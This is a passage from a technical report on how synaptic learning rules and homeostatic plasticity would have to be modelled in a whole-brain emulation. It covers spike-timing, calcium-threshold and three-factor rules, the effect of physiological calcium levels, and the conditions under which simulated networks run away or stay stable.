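|---|---|---|
| Excitatory to excitatory, cultured hippocampus | Strengthens | Weakens |
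| Excitatory to inhibitory, cultured hippocampus | No change | No change |
| Between layer 4 stellate cells, rat sensory cortex | Weakens | Weakens |
| From layer 4 to layer 2/3, same area | Strengthens | Weakens, even at delays over 100 ms |
| Onto Purkinje-like cells, electric fish | Weakens | Strengthens |

Purkinje-like cells are inhibitory output neurons, so the reversed rule may suit their role. The review *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* reports that the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, has several timing windows of its own, depending on the type of neuron. Another review, *Presynaptic Ionotropic Receptors Controlling and Modulating the Rules for Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, reports that timing rules also hold at human synapses. That is encouraging for a human emulation, but it doesn't give the constants for each type of synapse.

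### Triplets, firing rate and voltage

Real neurons fire in irregular trains, so one spike often has several partners within the window. The simplest approach is to add up the effects of all the pairs. Bi and Wang tested this with three spikes, 10 milliseconds apart. The presynaptic neuron fired either between two postsynaptic spikes (post-pre-post) or before and after a single postsynaptic spike (pre-post-pre). Both sequences contain one strengthening pair and one weakening pair with the same delays, so adding pairs predicts the same change for both. But post-pre-post strengthened synapses by 31.5 per cent on average, while pre-post-pre had almost no effect.

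Triplet rules, which Pfister and Gerstner put into their best-known form in 2006, handle this with an extra term. Each neuron leaves traces, quantities that jump by one at every spike and then decay. Let r be the trace of the presynaptic neuron, q a fast trace of the postsynaptic neuron and o a slower one. In a simple version,

at each postsynaptic spike, Δw = r × (A₊ + B × o)

at each presynaptic spike, Δw = −A₋ × q.

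The rule uses the trace values from just before the spike. With B = 0, it is the ordinary pair rule. In the post-pre-post case, o is still high from the first postsynaptic spike when the second arrives, so the synapse gains extra strength. The pre-post-pre case has only one postsynaptic spike, so the synapse doesn't gain this extra strength.

The same term makes the outcome depend on firing rate. If the two neurons fire independently at rates x and y, the average change per second is

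x × y × (A₊τ₊ − A₋τ₋) + B × τ₊ × τₒ × x × y²,

where τₒ is the decay time of the slow trace. If the bracket is negative, synapses weaken when the postsynaptic neuron fires slowly and strengthen when it fires fast. Experiments show a similar pattern. Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, note that in slices of cortex, pairing single spikes at low frequency caused only weakening. In the hippocampus, pairing at more than 5 per second strengthened synapses whatever the order of the spikes.

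Voltage-based rules, such as the one that Clopath and colleagues published in 2010, replace the postsynaptic spike with the voltage at the synapse. In simplified form,

dw/dt = A₊ × r × [u − θ₊] × [ū − θ₋] − A₋ × X × [ū − θ₋],

where u is the voltage now, ū its recent average, X the presynaptic spike train, and θ₊ and θ₋ two thresholds. Any bracket with a negative value counts as zero. This version allows a synapse to change when the local voltage rises without a full spike. However, it needs the voltage at each synapse, which a point neuron cannot provide.

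Neither kind of rule transfers easily between cell types. Bi and Wang compare two studies of the visual cortex. In layer 5, strengthening spike pairs seemed to override weakening ones, while in layer 2/3, the first pair suppressed the effect of later ones. Since the results differ even within one cortical area, constants measured once may not hold throughout the cortex.

### The calcium-threshold model

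Calcium-based rules describe a more direct cause of synaptic change, the calcium level in the spine. Calcium enters through NMDA receptors, which open fully only when transmitter has bound to them and the voltage has risen enough to expel a magnesium ion from the channel. According to the calcium hypothesis, a large, brief rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, and a smaller, longer one weakens it.

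*Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with a Calcium-Based Hebbian Rule* (Soares Girão, Risi and Chicca, 2025) reviews evidence that calcium causes synapses to strengthen and weaken. When researchers injected hippocampal neurons with a chemical that binds calcium, long-term potentiation no longer developed. Releasing calcium inside the cells strengthened their synapses. Calcium-binding chemicals also blocked long-term depression in the cerebellum and the visual cortex. These experiments changed calcium directly, so they are better evidence of cause than a correlation with spike timing.

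Graupner and Brunel turned the hypothesis into a compact model in 2012. The calcium level c jumps at each presynaptic and postsynaptic spike and then decays. Let ρ be the strength of the synapse on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out noise,

τ dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)(ρ* − ρ) + γₚ(1 − ρ)P − γₔρD.

P is 1 while c is above the potentiation threshold θₚ, and otherwise 0. D is defined the same way for the lower depression threshold θₔ. The constants γₚ and γₔ set the speed of strengthening and weakening. When calcium is low, only the first term acts, and it moves the synapse's strength towards 0 if it is below ρ* and towards 1 if it is above. This would fit Dorkenwald and colleagues' tentative evidence for small and large synaptic states. Inglebert and colleagues used a version without the first term, so that a synapse can stay at any strength between its limits.

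In this invented example, two thresholds produce a timing rule. A presynaptic spike adds 0.5 units of calcium and a postsynaptic spike adds 1. Calcium decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The depression threshold is 1.02 and the potentiation threshold is 1.25. If calcium crosses both thresholds, the synapse strengthens.

| Calcium entry | Presynaptic spike 10 ms first | Postsynaptic spike 10 ms first |
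|---|---|---|
| Full | Peak 1.30, strengthens | Peak 1.11, weakens |
| 6 per cent lower | Peak 1.23, weakens | Peak 1.04, weakens |
| 25 per cent lower | Peak 0.98, no change | Peak 0.83, no change |

The spikes are identical in every row. A small reduction in calcium turns strengthening into weakening, and a larger one stops learning altogether.

Inglebert and colleagues note that modellers can reproduce all the timing windows found in experiments by moving the two thresholds. This may be because most synapses share one mechanism with different settings, or because the model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Soares Girão and colleagues' rule also reproduces results on both timing and firing rate, but some of its features were chosen to suit electronic circuits. For example, it weakens synapses in fixed steps because such signals travel more reliably on a chip. A good match to laboratory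 protocols is therefore weak evidence that a brain uses the rule.

### Calcium levels in a living brain

The invented table follows a pattern that Inglebert and colleagues found in real synapses. Experimenters usually bathe brain tissue in fluid with 2 to 3 millimoles of calcium per litre (mM), because this makes recordings more stable. The fluid in a living brain typically has about 1.3 mM, and in the rodent hippocampus it stays below 1.8 mM. Bi and Poo used 3 mM in 1998 and worked at room temperature, which can also affect plasticity.

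Inglebert and colleagues repeated the timing experiment at different calcium levels in the connection between CA3 and CA1, two parts of the hippocampus. They paired single spikes 100 or 150 times, about once every three seconds. The table gives the average change in strength.

| Calcium in the fluid | Presynaptic spike first | Postsynaptic spike first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mM | +24% | −32% |
| 2.5 mM | +47% | −10% |
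| 1.8 mM | −27% | −29% |
| 1.5 mM | −3% (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
| 1.3 mM | 0% | +6% (not significant) |

The classic rule appears only in the top two rows. At 1.8 mM, both orders weaken the synapse, and at the normal level for a living brain, neither has a detectable effect. The group also measured calcium inside the spines. At 3 mM, two and a half times as much entered when the presynaptic spike came first as when it came second. At 1.3 mM, only 1.3 times as much entered, so the amount of calcium was no longer a good indicator of which spike came first.

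Plasticity returned when neurons fired faster or in bursts. At 1.3 mM calcium, pairing single spikes ten times per second strengthened synapses by 29 per cent when the presynaptic spike came first and weakened them by 25 per cent when it came second. Replacing the single postsynaptic spike with a burst of three, at the original slow rate, restored only the weakening. At 1.8 mM, bursts of three or four postsynaptic spikes also produced strengthening.

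A calcium model accounted for most of this. Fitted to the slow single-spike experiments, it predicted the results at higher pairing rates fairly accurately. In addition to the sum of the calcium from each neuron, the model needed an extra contribution when both were active together. This contribution decayed over about 130 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the rest, so it builds up during rapid firing, which explains why the pairing rate matters.

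For an emulation, the difference could be large. Inglebert and colleagues cite figures showing that about 80 per cent of firing events in CA3 and CA1 neurons of resting rats are single spikes, and the rest are bursts. If whether one neuron fires a single spike or a burst is independent of the other, about 64 per cent of their joint events consist of one spike each. An emulated hippocampus using the 1998 rule would change weights at every close pairing of this kind, while the living synapses would mostly stay as they were.

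However, a finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a small change. At 1.3 mM, when the presynaptic spike came first, the synapses were at 100 ± 12 per cent of their original strength afterwards, based on 13 recordings. With that much uncertainty, a real change of about 10 per cent could easily go undetected, and it could alter the whole network over months of subjective time (time as the emulation lives it).

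The experiment also covers only one type of connection, in tissue outside the body. Inglebert and colleagues cite similar changes in the cerebellum, but direct evidence from the cortex was still missing in 2022, when *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* simulated connections between large layer 5 neurons at 1.2 mM calcium. Changes became much smaller, and the neurons had to fire at 30 spikes per second for strengthening and 20 for weakening. This is in the same direction as the hippocampal result, but a simulation can't independently confirm it.

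Indirect support comes from living animals. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In a seminar on *A nonlinear shot noise model for calcium-based synaptic plasticity*, Wang pointed out that networks with the usual timing rule predict much faster changes in place cell activity than experimenters observe.

Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on a larger scale in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*. They simulated ten minutes of activity in 211,712 neurons of rat sensory cortex, using a calcium rule at a calcium concentration of about 1 mM. Fewer than 18 per cent of connections changed, and most of the change came in the first one or two minutes. An ordinary pair rule applied to the same spikes kept changing weights by the same amount throughout. The comparison was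 not quite even, since the pair rule's changes did not feed back into the network's activity. But it shows that the same spikes can produce very different weights under rules that both have experimental support.

An emulation has no fluid around its neurons, so its builder must choose the calcium level or simulate it. A fixed value may not be good enough, because the level changes with brain state. Inglebert and colleagues cite a difference of 0.11 mM between sleep and waking in adult mice, and a rise of 0.26 mM under anaesthesia. In their fitted model, a single pair of spikes 10 milliseconds apart begins to weaken a synapse at 1.13 mM, so these shifts could determine whether the synapse changes at all.

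### Learning from events seconds apart

All the rules described so far require the two neurons to be active within a fraction of a second of each other. But animals can link things several seconds apart, and in the hippocampus a single event is sometimes enough.

In 2017 Bittner and colleagues described a form of plasticity that works over seconds, which they called behavioural-timescale plasticity. They recorded from CA1 neurons in mice running on a treadmill and triggered plateau potentials, large rises in voltage that last far longer than a spike and let a lot of calcium into the dendrites. After one or a few plateaus at the same spot, the neuron usually became a place cell for that part of the track. Experiments in slices showed that inputs active seconds before or after a plateau could grow stronger, even if they had not caused the neuron to fire.

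A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds, so one plateau potential can strengthen a neuron's inputs from a long stretch of track. No number of spike pairings within 20 milliseconds would do this in one lap.

Milstein and colleagues later found that the direction of change depends on the synapse's existing strength. In cells that already had a place field (the area in which a place cell fires), a plateau somewhere else could shift the field by strengthening weak inputs and weakening strong ones. A simplified version of their model is

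dw/dt = k₊(w_max − w) × f₊(e × p) − k₋w × f₋(e × p).

The trace e records recent presynaptic activity, p records the plateau, and their product measures how much the two overlap in time. The functions f₊ and f₋ are S-shaped curves, w_max is the highest possible weight, and k₊ and k₋ set the speeds of strengthening and weakening. A weight near zero can increase much more than it can decrease, and the reverse is true near w_max.

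Inglebert and colleagues suggest that one calcium model might eventually cover the plasticity driven by both spikes and plateaus. Even with such a model, the forward dynamics would have to produce plateaus at the right moments. In CA1, plateaus depend on local inhibition and on how inputs from different regions meet on the dendrites. Point neurons have no dendrites, so the builder would need a more detailed neuron or an artificial trigger. The best evidence for this form of plasticity comes from CA1, and how much of the brain uses it is unclear.

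### Different rules on different branches

A pyramidal neuron has two main sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites spread around the cell body, and apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the cortex, where they receive different inputs. Ecker and colleagues note that slice experiments had already shown that plasticity depends on a synapse's position, but it was uncertain whether this mattered during ordinary learning.

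In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama followed individual synapses on layer 2/3 neurons in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a movement. On basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, roughly as Hebb's rule requires. On apical dendrites, activity together with neighbouring synapses better predicted strengthening. Blocking the neurons' firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones.

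The blocking experiment shows that firing contributes to strengthening in one part of the neuron and is much less necessary in another. The correlations alone could not show this, because they could have reflected different inputs to the two sets of branches. A model that gives every synapse on a cell the same spike-timing rule would be wrong for the apical synapses, even if its timing window came from the same type of neuron.

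It is less clear whether the neuron really has two mechanisms. A neuron's spikes spread back into its dendrites and grow weaker with distance. They may bring in enough calcium near the cell body but not further out, where synapses might need active neighbours to reach the same threshold. This idea fits the model in *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, a calcium rule that takes neighbouring synapses into account and doesn't need precise spike timing. In the paper's simulations, synapses with small rises in calcium weakened while more active ones strengthened, much as inactive spines shrink beside growing ones in living animals.

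If one calcium mechanism explains both results, a builder could use a single rule but would have to simulate voltage and calcium along every branch. With simpler neurons, the builder would need a separate rule for each compartment. Both approaches require knowing where each synapse sits, and a connectome at least records which branch it is on.

### Signals that decide what is stored

Two connected neurons are very often active together, and most of that joint activity is not worth storing. In a three-factor rule, activity in the two neurons marks the synapse between them as eligible for change, and a third signal determines whether it changes. This signal is often a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that many neurons receive at about the same time.

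The usual equations are

de/dt = −e/τₑ + H(pre, post)

dw/dt = η × M(t) × e(t).

H is any Hebbian rule, such as the timing rule above. Its output feeds into the eligibility trace e rather than directly into the weight, and the trace fades over the time τₑ. M is the third factor, often the dopamine level relative to normal. If M is zero, the trace fades without changing the weight. In many models, a dip in dopamine makes M negative, so a pairing that would have strengthened the synapse weakens it.

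The trace e lets a synapse respond to a reward that comes after the activity that led to it. Suppose that one pairing sets e to 1 and that τₑ is one second. If dopamine arrives after half a second, e is 0.61 and the synapse changes by 61 per cent of the maximum. If it arrives after three seconds, e is 0.05 and the synapse changes by only 5 per cent.

The sea slug *Aplysia* is an early example of a similar principle. A light touch on its siphon, followed by a shock to its tail, makes the slug withdraw more strongly at the next touch. Bi and Poo's review explains that the touch raises calcium in a sensory neuron and that the shock makes another neuron release serotonin. An enzyme in the sensory neuron responds especially strongly to calcium and serotonin together, and it helps strengthen the connection. The effect is greater when the touch comes before the shock. Later work found that the postsynaptic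 neuron also takes part in this change, which researchers had long considered entirely presynaptic.

More direct evidence for a trace came from the mouse striatum in 2014. Yagishita et al. activated single spines together with the neuron's firing and released dopamine at different times. The spines grew substantially only if the dopamine arrived within about two seconds after the activity. In 2015, He et al. reported separate traces for strengthening and weakening in the visual cortex. Noradrenaline converted the strengthening trace into a change in the synapse, and serotonin converted the weakening trace. A single M for the whole brain would therefore be too simple.

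These traces are also too short to explain many kinds of learning on their own. An animal can learn to avoid a food that made it ill hours later, but a trace lasts only one or two seconds. Something else must bridge the gap, such as a memory that the brain reactivates when the illness begins. The equation also doesn't specify how M is produced. In an emulation, M would come from simulated dopamine neurons, whose own synapses change with experience, and errors there could affect what the emulation learns to want.

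Behavioural-timescale plasticity has almost the same form, with the plateau in place of dopamine. But a plateau occurs in one neuron, while dopamine reaches many, so two models could use nearly identical equations and still store very different things.

### How many rules an emulation needs

Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, a survey of learning rules for artificial spiking networks, conclude that biological plasticity cannot be reduced to a single timing mechanism. For an emulation, the update equation from the start of the report needs more inputs:

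w(t+1) = f₂(s(t), w(t), k, d, m(t)).

Here k is the type of synapse, including the types of both neurons, d is its position on the dendrite, and m is its chemical surroundings, such as the levels of calcium and dopamine. The variable m could be part of s, but many models leave it out, and the calcium experiments show the effects this can have.

The number of separate rules could be very large. Even 100 types of neuron give 10,000 ordered pairs, and position multiplies that number. Many of those pairs don't connect, and others probably share a rule. The best hope of keeping the number manageable is a common calcium mechanism whose thresholds vary with k and whose calcium level depends on d and m. A builder would then need one equation and a long table of constants. Inhibitory synapses and synapses with partly presynaptic mechanisms, such as those in *Aplysia*, might still need their own equations.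 For instance, early results in Bi and Poo's review indicate that inhibitory synapses in cultured hippocampal neurons change with spike timing without needing NMDA receptors.

Assigning the wrong rule to a synapse can reverse the direction of its weight changes as well as alter the speed of learning. In *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, simulations with the same firing rates produced opposite weight changes across sleep and waking, depending on whether the rule was Hebbian or reversed.

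A scan can show a synapse's position and often its broad type. But the synapse's chemical surroundings change from moment to moment, so even a perfect reading from preserved tissue would soon be out of date. The emulation has to compute these surroundings as it runs, which requires models of how neurons and their supporting cells release and remove each substance, and of how its level changes between sleep and waking.

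## Why learning rules run away and what restrains them

An emulation could have the right learning rule at every synapse and still fail within a minute of starting, because most of the rules described so far reinforce their own effects. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, and the extra firing strengthens the synapse again. The extra spikes also strengthen other synapses in the network. Weakening can reinforce itself in the same way until the network stops firing.

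Living brains mostly avoid both outcomes, partly through homeostatic plasticity, which pushes a neuron's activity back towards its set point. But most of the homeostatic plasticity that biologists have measured seems far too slow to prevent them on its own.

### How a Hebbian synapse runs away

Take a neuron with one input that fires at a steady rate x, and let the neuron's own rate be y = wx. Hebb's rule, dw/dt = ηxy, then becomes

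dw/dt = ηx²w = w/T, where T = 1/(ηx²).

The solution is w(t) = w(0) × exp(t/T), so the weight grows exponentially. If T is one minute, the weight is 2.7 times its starting value after one minute and about 22,000 times after ten.

No real synapse could grow that much, because it would run out of space. But limiting how much each synapse can grow isn't enough to keep a neuron stable, as Zenke and Gerstner (2017) explain in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*. If every synapse can grow by up to 50 per cent, they might all do so at once, and the neuron's activity would very likely become pathological.

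Now add a process that scales the weight down when the neuron fires above a target rate y₀, and up when it fires below it:

dw/dt = w × [1/T + (1 − y/y₀)/S].

S is the time constant of the scaling. The weight stops changing when the bracket equals zero, which happens at

y = y₀ × (1 + S/T).

The table shows where the rate settles if T is one minute and the target is 3 spikes per second.

| Scaling time S | Multiple of the target | Final rate (spikes per second) |
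|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 61 | 183 |
| 1 day | 1,441 | 4,323 |

No neuron can fire 4,323 times per second, so the control has failed in the last row. Starting from the target, the rate would pass 300 spikes per second in less than five minutes. The final rate depends only on the ratio S/T, so learning ten times more slowly lowers it just as much as scaling ten times faster.

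The equation assumes the neuron senses its own rate instantly. A real cell has to average its activity over some period, perhaps through its calcium level. If the scaling responds to a running average with time constant τ, the rate in this model oscillates whenever τ is longer than 1/[4(1/S + 1/T)], which is 1.4 seconds for the top row of the table. If τ were ten minutes, the rate would overshoot to about 2.4 times the target, then swing above and below its final level roughly every six minutes.

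These swings fade, but in other systems a delay can make control fail. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017), in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, compare the problem to balancing a rod on a moving cart. In their simulation, a controller that averaged the rod's recent movements over 10 milliseconds kept it upright. When the controller averaged over 200 milliseconds, the rod swung back and forth, and at 300 milliseconds it fell. The review *Models of Metaplasticity* found that weights oscillated in most of the learning models it examined when homeostasis was much slower than Hebbian change, particularly if the homeostatic force was strong.

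### Known restraints

The best-studied restraint is synaptic scaling, which Gina Turrigiano and colleagues described in 1998. They grew neurons from rat cortex in a dish and used drugs to change their activity. If the neurons fired too much, their excitatory synapses weakened over the next day or two, and if they fell silent, the synapses strengthened. Each neuron multiplies all its input weights by about the same factor, and Zenke and Gerstner give 0.78 as an example. With that factor, weights of 1, 2 and 4 would become 0.78, 1.56 and 3.12. Their ratios stay the same, so a memory that depends on the relative strengths of synapses could survive. Part of the scaling down may happen during sleep.

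Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a different restraint in 1982. In their rule, which neuroscientists call the BCM rule after their initials, the boundary between strengthening and weakening moves. A common version is

dw/dt = η × x × y × (y − θ), where θ = ȳ²/y₀

and ȳ is the neuron's recent average rate. Active synapses strengthen when the neuron fires faster than θ and weaken when it fires more slowly. Suppose the target is 5 spikes per second. A neuron that averages 5 has a threshold of 5. If its average rises to 10, the threshold rises to 20, and firing at 10 now weakens the active synapses. The square is essential. If θ simply equalled the average, a neuron firing steadily at any rate would sit exactly at its threshold, and nothing would bring it back to the target.

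The sliding threshold, θ, must also respond quickly to changes in the firing rate. For a single neuron with constant input, the rate settles only if the averaging time is shorter than the learning time, which is how long a small deviation from the target would take to grow 2.7-fold if θ stayed fixed. When Zenke and colleagues made the averaging time about 11 per cent longer than the learning time, the rate went into an unstable oscillation. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether real neurons have a sliding threshold.

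A neuron can also change its own excitability rather than its synapses, mainly by adding or removing ion channels. After a long period of strong input, it may need more current to fire a spike. Remme and Wadman (2012), in *Homeostatic Scaling of Excitability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated a network in which both excitatory and inhibitory neurons adjusted their excitability. Each neuron adjusts independently, so a change that suits one cell can upset the balance between excitation and inhibition around it. The network's stability depended critically on how fast the excitatory neurons adapted compared with the inhibitory ones.

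Inhibitory synapses can learn too. In 2011 Tim Vogels and colleagues proposed a rule that, in terms of firing rates, is

dv/dt = η × z × (y − y₀),

where v is the weight of an inhibitory synapse and z is the firing rate of the inhibitory neuron. If the receiving neuron fires above its target, its active inhibitory synapses grow stronger and bring the rate down. The team also simulated memories as groups of neurons with strong mutual connections. Inhibition grew until these groups were about as quiet as the rest of the network, yet extra input could still reactivate them. In principle this rule can act fast. In experiments, however, rate control through inhibitory plasticity appears to be fairly slow, according to Zenke and Gerstner.

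### The timescale mismatch

The toy neuron suggests that homeostasis must be about as fast as learning. *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) tested this in a network of 25,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. The neurons fired irregularly, about three times per second, and the synapses between excitatory neurons followed the triplet rule. Each neuron kept a running average of its firing rate, and the rule weakened synapses more when that average was above the target. The team varied the averaging time in steps of one second and ran each network for up to 24 simulated hours.

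Networks with averaging times between 3 and 25 seconds remained stable. Activity ran away above about 25 seconds, and networks tended to fall silent below 3 seconds.

The upper limit is so short because the network amplifies small changes. More than 90 per cent of each neuron's input came from other neurons in the network, so any extra firing soon returned as extra input. With learning switched off, the team measured how the average rate r depended on the excitatory weight w and fitted the formula

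r = h/(1 − g × w/w₀),

where w₀ is the original weight, h is 0.163 spikes per second and g, the strength of the feedback, is 0.9476. At the original weight, this gives 3.1 spikes per second. If every excitatory weight is 1 per cent higher, it gives 3.8, and if they are 2 per cent higher, it gives 4.9. A shared scanning error of only a few per cent could therefore disturb an emulation with feedback this strong before it had learned anything.

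The same analysis gives the longest averaging time that keeps the network stable:

τ_max = h × L/(g × κ).

Here κ is the target of 3 spikes per second, and L is the effective time constant of learning, 476 seconds. The result is about 27 seconds, close to the 25 seconds found in the simulations. Slower learning would allow a longer averaging time, and Zenke and colleagues chose their learning speed partly to save computing time. They concluded that the sensor must respond within seconds to minutes.

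Low firing rates should help, because in theory τ_max falls with the fourth power of the background rate. Neurons that fired half as often could average their activity over a period 16 times as long. But the formula stops matching the simulations at low rates, because the neurons begin to fire together.

When the team replaced the sliding threshold with synaptic scaling, the scaling also had to be about as fast as learning. Activity became unstable if the scaling was too slow and oscillated if it was too fast.

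In the stable runs, the neurons started with widely different firing rates but ended up clustered slightly above the target. If this happened in an emulation, the control would erase differences between neurons that the scan had preserved. In further simulations with slower learning, Zenke and colleagues found that some networks became unstable after 22 hours even though their sensors were fast enough. They suspected that structure emerging in the weights was the cause. Lowering the maximum weight prevented these late failures, as did starting with the weights from an earlier stable run. An emulation could therefore pass an eight-hour test and still become unstable later.

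Zenke and Gerstner think any published limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not 100. Synaptic scaling in a dish takes about a day, roughly 3,500 times longer than 25 seconds. Some experiments on shifting plasticity thresholds have found effects within tens of minutes, while others have found them after days.

In 2017 Zenke and colleagues showed that a network's activity can run away within 10 to 20 seconds under slower control. This happened in one version with a sliding threshold that averaged activity over three minutes, and in another with synaptic scaling that measured the firing rate within ten seconds but took an hour to act.

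Real synapses may learn more slowly than experiments in slices suggest, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Inglebert and colleagues found that pairs of single spikes had no detectable effect at the calcium level of a living brain, which supports slower learning. In the toy model, however, if scaling takes a day, learning must take at least ten days to keep the rate within 10 per cent of the target. That might suit parts of the cortex that change over days, but the hippocampus has to store single events as they happen.

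The other possibility is that brains have fast restraints that most models leave out. The 2017 paper suggests several. In one experiment on single neurons, a simulated increase in background input quickly reduced the strengthening of synapses but not their weakening, which could make a busy network less likely to run away. Another candidate is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons release when their NMDA receptors are very active. It spreads through cell membranes and disappears within tens of seconds, so its level could signal to nearby synapses how active the area is. Whether either mechanism stabilizes a real network is unknown.

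Experiments could test for a fast sliding threshold. According to the 2013 model, a standard procedure for weakening synapses should have a very different effect on a neuron that has been firing for about a minute than on one that has been silent. An experimenter could estimate the neuron's averaging time by varying how long it fires before the procedure.

### Fast control without forgetting

Fast control causes a new problem if it holds activity at a single level, as a thermostat holds temperature. Neurons carry information by firing above or below their average, and the control would counteract every such change. If it had a time constant of two seconds, as in an example from Zenke and Gerstner, a neuron could still respond to a stimulus lasting half a second but would gradually stop responding to one that lasted more than five seconds.

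Their simulation of a single neuron shows that this kind of control can also erase learning. Forty of the neuron's inputs switched together between a low rate and a high one, while another 400 fired at a constant low rate. With a threshold that took an hour to adjust, every weight reached its limit. With a ten-second threshold, the firing rate stayed under control, but the 40 informative inputs ended up weaker than the 400 uninformative ones.

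One proposal is therefore to keep activity within a range. One fast process acts when activity is too high and another when it is too low, and Hebbian learning works as usual between these limits. For a given stimulus, the neuron can settle at either a high or a low level of activity. Both levels are stable, so a memory can last whether somebody recalls it every few minutes or once a year.

For the upper limit, they use heterosynaptic plasticity, which changes synapses that were not active. Chistiakova, Bannon and colleagues (2015), in *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, argue that it is a strong candidate for this role because it makes synapses compete and works about as fast as Hebbian learning. Experiments that monitor only one or a few inactive synapses could easily miss it. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has 10,000 equal inputs and learning strengthens 100 of them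 by 50 per cent. Weakening each of the other 9,900 by only 0.5 per cent would almost exactly cancel the increase in total input.

The lower limit is more speculative. It requires synapses to grow slightly stronger whenever the presynaptic neuron fires, even if the postsynaptic neuron is silent. Direct evidence would be a slow rise in synaptic strength while only the presynaptic neuron is active. But experimenters could easily mistake such a rise for an unstable recording and discard the data.

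With both limits in place, a simulated network learned four patterns and could recall them while its synapses continued to change. The scheme can therefore work, but there is no proof that brains use it. The network also depended on carefully chosen starting weights and connectivity. A neuron that responded to nothing would never learn to respond, and in a larger network every neuron could end up responding to the same feature.

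Zenke and Gerstner therefore propose that fast processes prevent runaway activity, while slow homeostasis gives silent neurons another chance to respond, makes overactive ones more selective, and keeps inhibition at a suitable level. If so, an emulation would need both, with the right settings for each. Some researchers have begun to use automated searches to find combinations of rules that stay stable together.

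### When homeostasis does the damage

Homeostasis can cause instability as well as prevent it. Harnack, Pelko and colleagues found in *Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation* (2015) that homeostatic control that works well in single neurons can make an otherwise stable network oscillate indefinitely. Slowing the homeostasis prevents this, and the stronger the connections within the network, the slower it has to be.

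Hebbian learning, by contrast, requires fast homeostasis. In the 2013 simulations, homeostasis had to be fast because the network's feedback was strong. The two findings are compatible because Harnack and colleagues started with networks that were stable without homeostasis. But an emulation would have to satisfy both requirements, and only a limited range of speeds may do so. That range would depend on the wiring, so a builder could not simply copy the settings from one brain region to another.

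Homeostasis can also reach its target and still leave a network unhealthy. In 2008 Flavio Fröhlich, Maxim Bazhenov and Terrence Sejnowski modelled cortex that had lost some of its input, as can happen after an injury. Firing fell at first, and synaptic scaling strengthened the excitatory connections between pyramidal cells until the average rate returned to its target. If only a small fraction of the cells had lost their input, the network behaved almost normally. Above a critical fraction, it produced slow, regular bursts like the abnormal discharges in some brain disorders and transmitted information poorly.

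The average firing rate recovered in every case, so a builder who monitored only that rate would miss the problem. An emulation could easily lose input too. A virtual body might provide sight and hearing but very little touch, and almost none of the signals that normally come from the gut and other organs. If the simulated cortex scaled up its connections to compensate, it might develop similar bursts even with a perfect scan. Freezing the weights or supplying artificial activity in place of the missing signals would prevent this failure, but nobody knows how realistic the artificial activity would have to be.

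Neurons that adjust their ion channels can go wrong in a similar way. In 2014 Timothy O'Leary, Alex Williams, Alessio Franci and Eve Marder built a model in which each neuron uses its calcium level to control how fast it makes each type of channel. The set point follows from how channel production responds to calcium, and is not stored as a separate number. When the team removed one type of channel, some cells recovered by adjusting the others, while in other cells the adjustment itself caused the loss of function, depending on which channels the cell had.

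Self-correction may reduce the effect of scanning errors in ion-channel densities, but O'Leary and colleagues' model suggests that it can also make the cell function worse. The effect of a wrong set point is more predictable. In the scaling equation, a target that is 20 per cent too low makes the final rate 20 per cent too low.

### A cortical model that needed no added homeostasis

Zenke and colleagues worked with simple neurons and a rule based on spike timing. Ecker and colleagues simulated 211,712 detailed cortical neurons with a calcium-based rule. For ten simulated minutes, they presented ten input patterns in random order, one every half second. The simulation didn't run away, and the excitatory neurons' firing rates stayed steady throughout, even though the team had added no homeostatic mechanism.

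Only about 7 per cent of synapses changed. About 5 per cent weakened and 2 per cent strengthened, but the strengthened synapses changed by more, so the total gains and losses roughly balanced. Most earlier network models that learned continuously had needed some additional control to stay stable.

The team also started the network in an unhealthy state by raising the calcium level outside the cells, which made synapses release transmitter more readily and caused the neurons to fire in synchronized bursts. Within a minute, synapses had weakened on average and the bursts had given way to irregular firing. The learning rule thus did what would normally require a homeostatic process. A pair rule applied to the same spikes did not produce this weakening.

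Several things may explain the stability. At a realistic calcium level, most spikes don't push a synapse past either threshold, so most synapses stay as they are. Transmitter release was also very unreliable, with a probability of about 4 per cent per spike at connections between pyramidal cells. The model covered only one cortical area, and the team injected a noisy signal into the cell bodies to replace excitation from the rest of the brain. Because learning couldn't strengthen that signal, the feedback that destabilized Zenke and colleagues' network may have been weaker. If so, a whole-brain emulation would be harder to keep stable, because the excitation that the signal replaced would come from neurons that also learn.

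In the reviews *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that simpler networks with calcium rules had already shown this kind of stability. Ecker and colleagues replied that they had meant the result as a check on their more detailed model, not as their main finding.

Another reviewer asked whether the network had learned anything useful. If it hadn't, the small changes might only reflect too little plasticity. Learning something substantial could require much larger changes, which might destabilize the network.

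The authors replied that they had not designed the model to perform a task, and that it is still unclear what counts as learning in a primary sensory area. They hypothesized that such an area learns to represent the features of its input. As evidence, they reported that the changes depended on which patterns the network received, and that its responses became more reliable. For example, one group of neurons that had responded to two patterns split into two groups, one for each pattern. The order in which groups became active also varied less between presentations, although single neurons became slightly less reliable.

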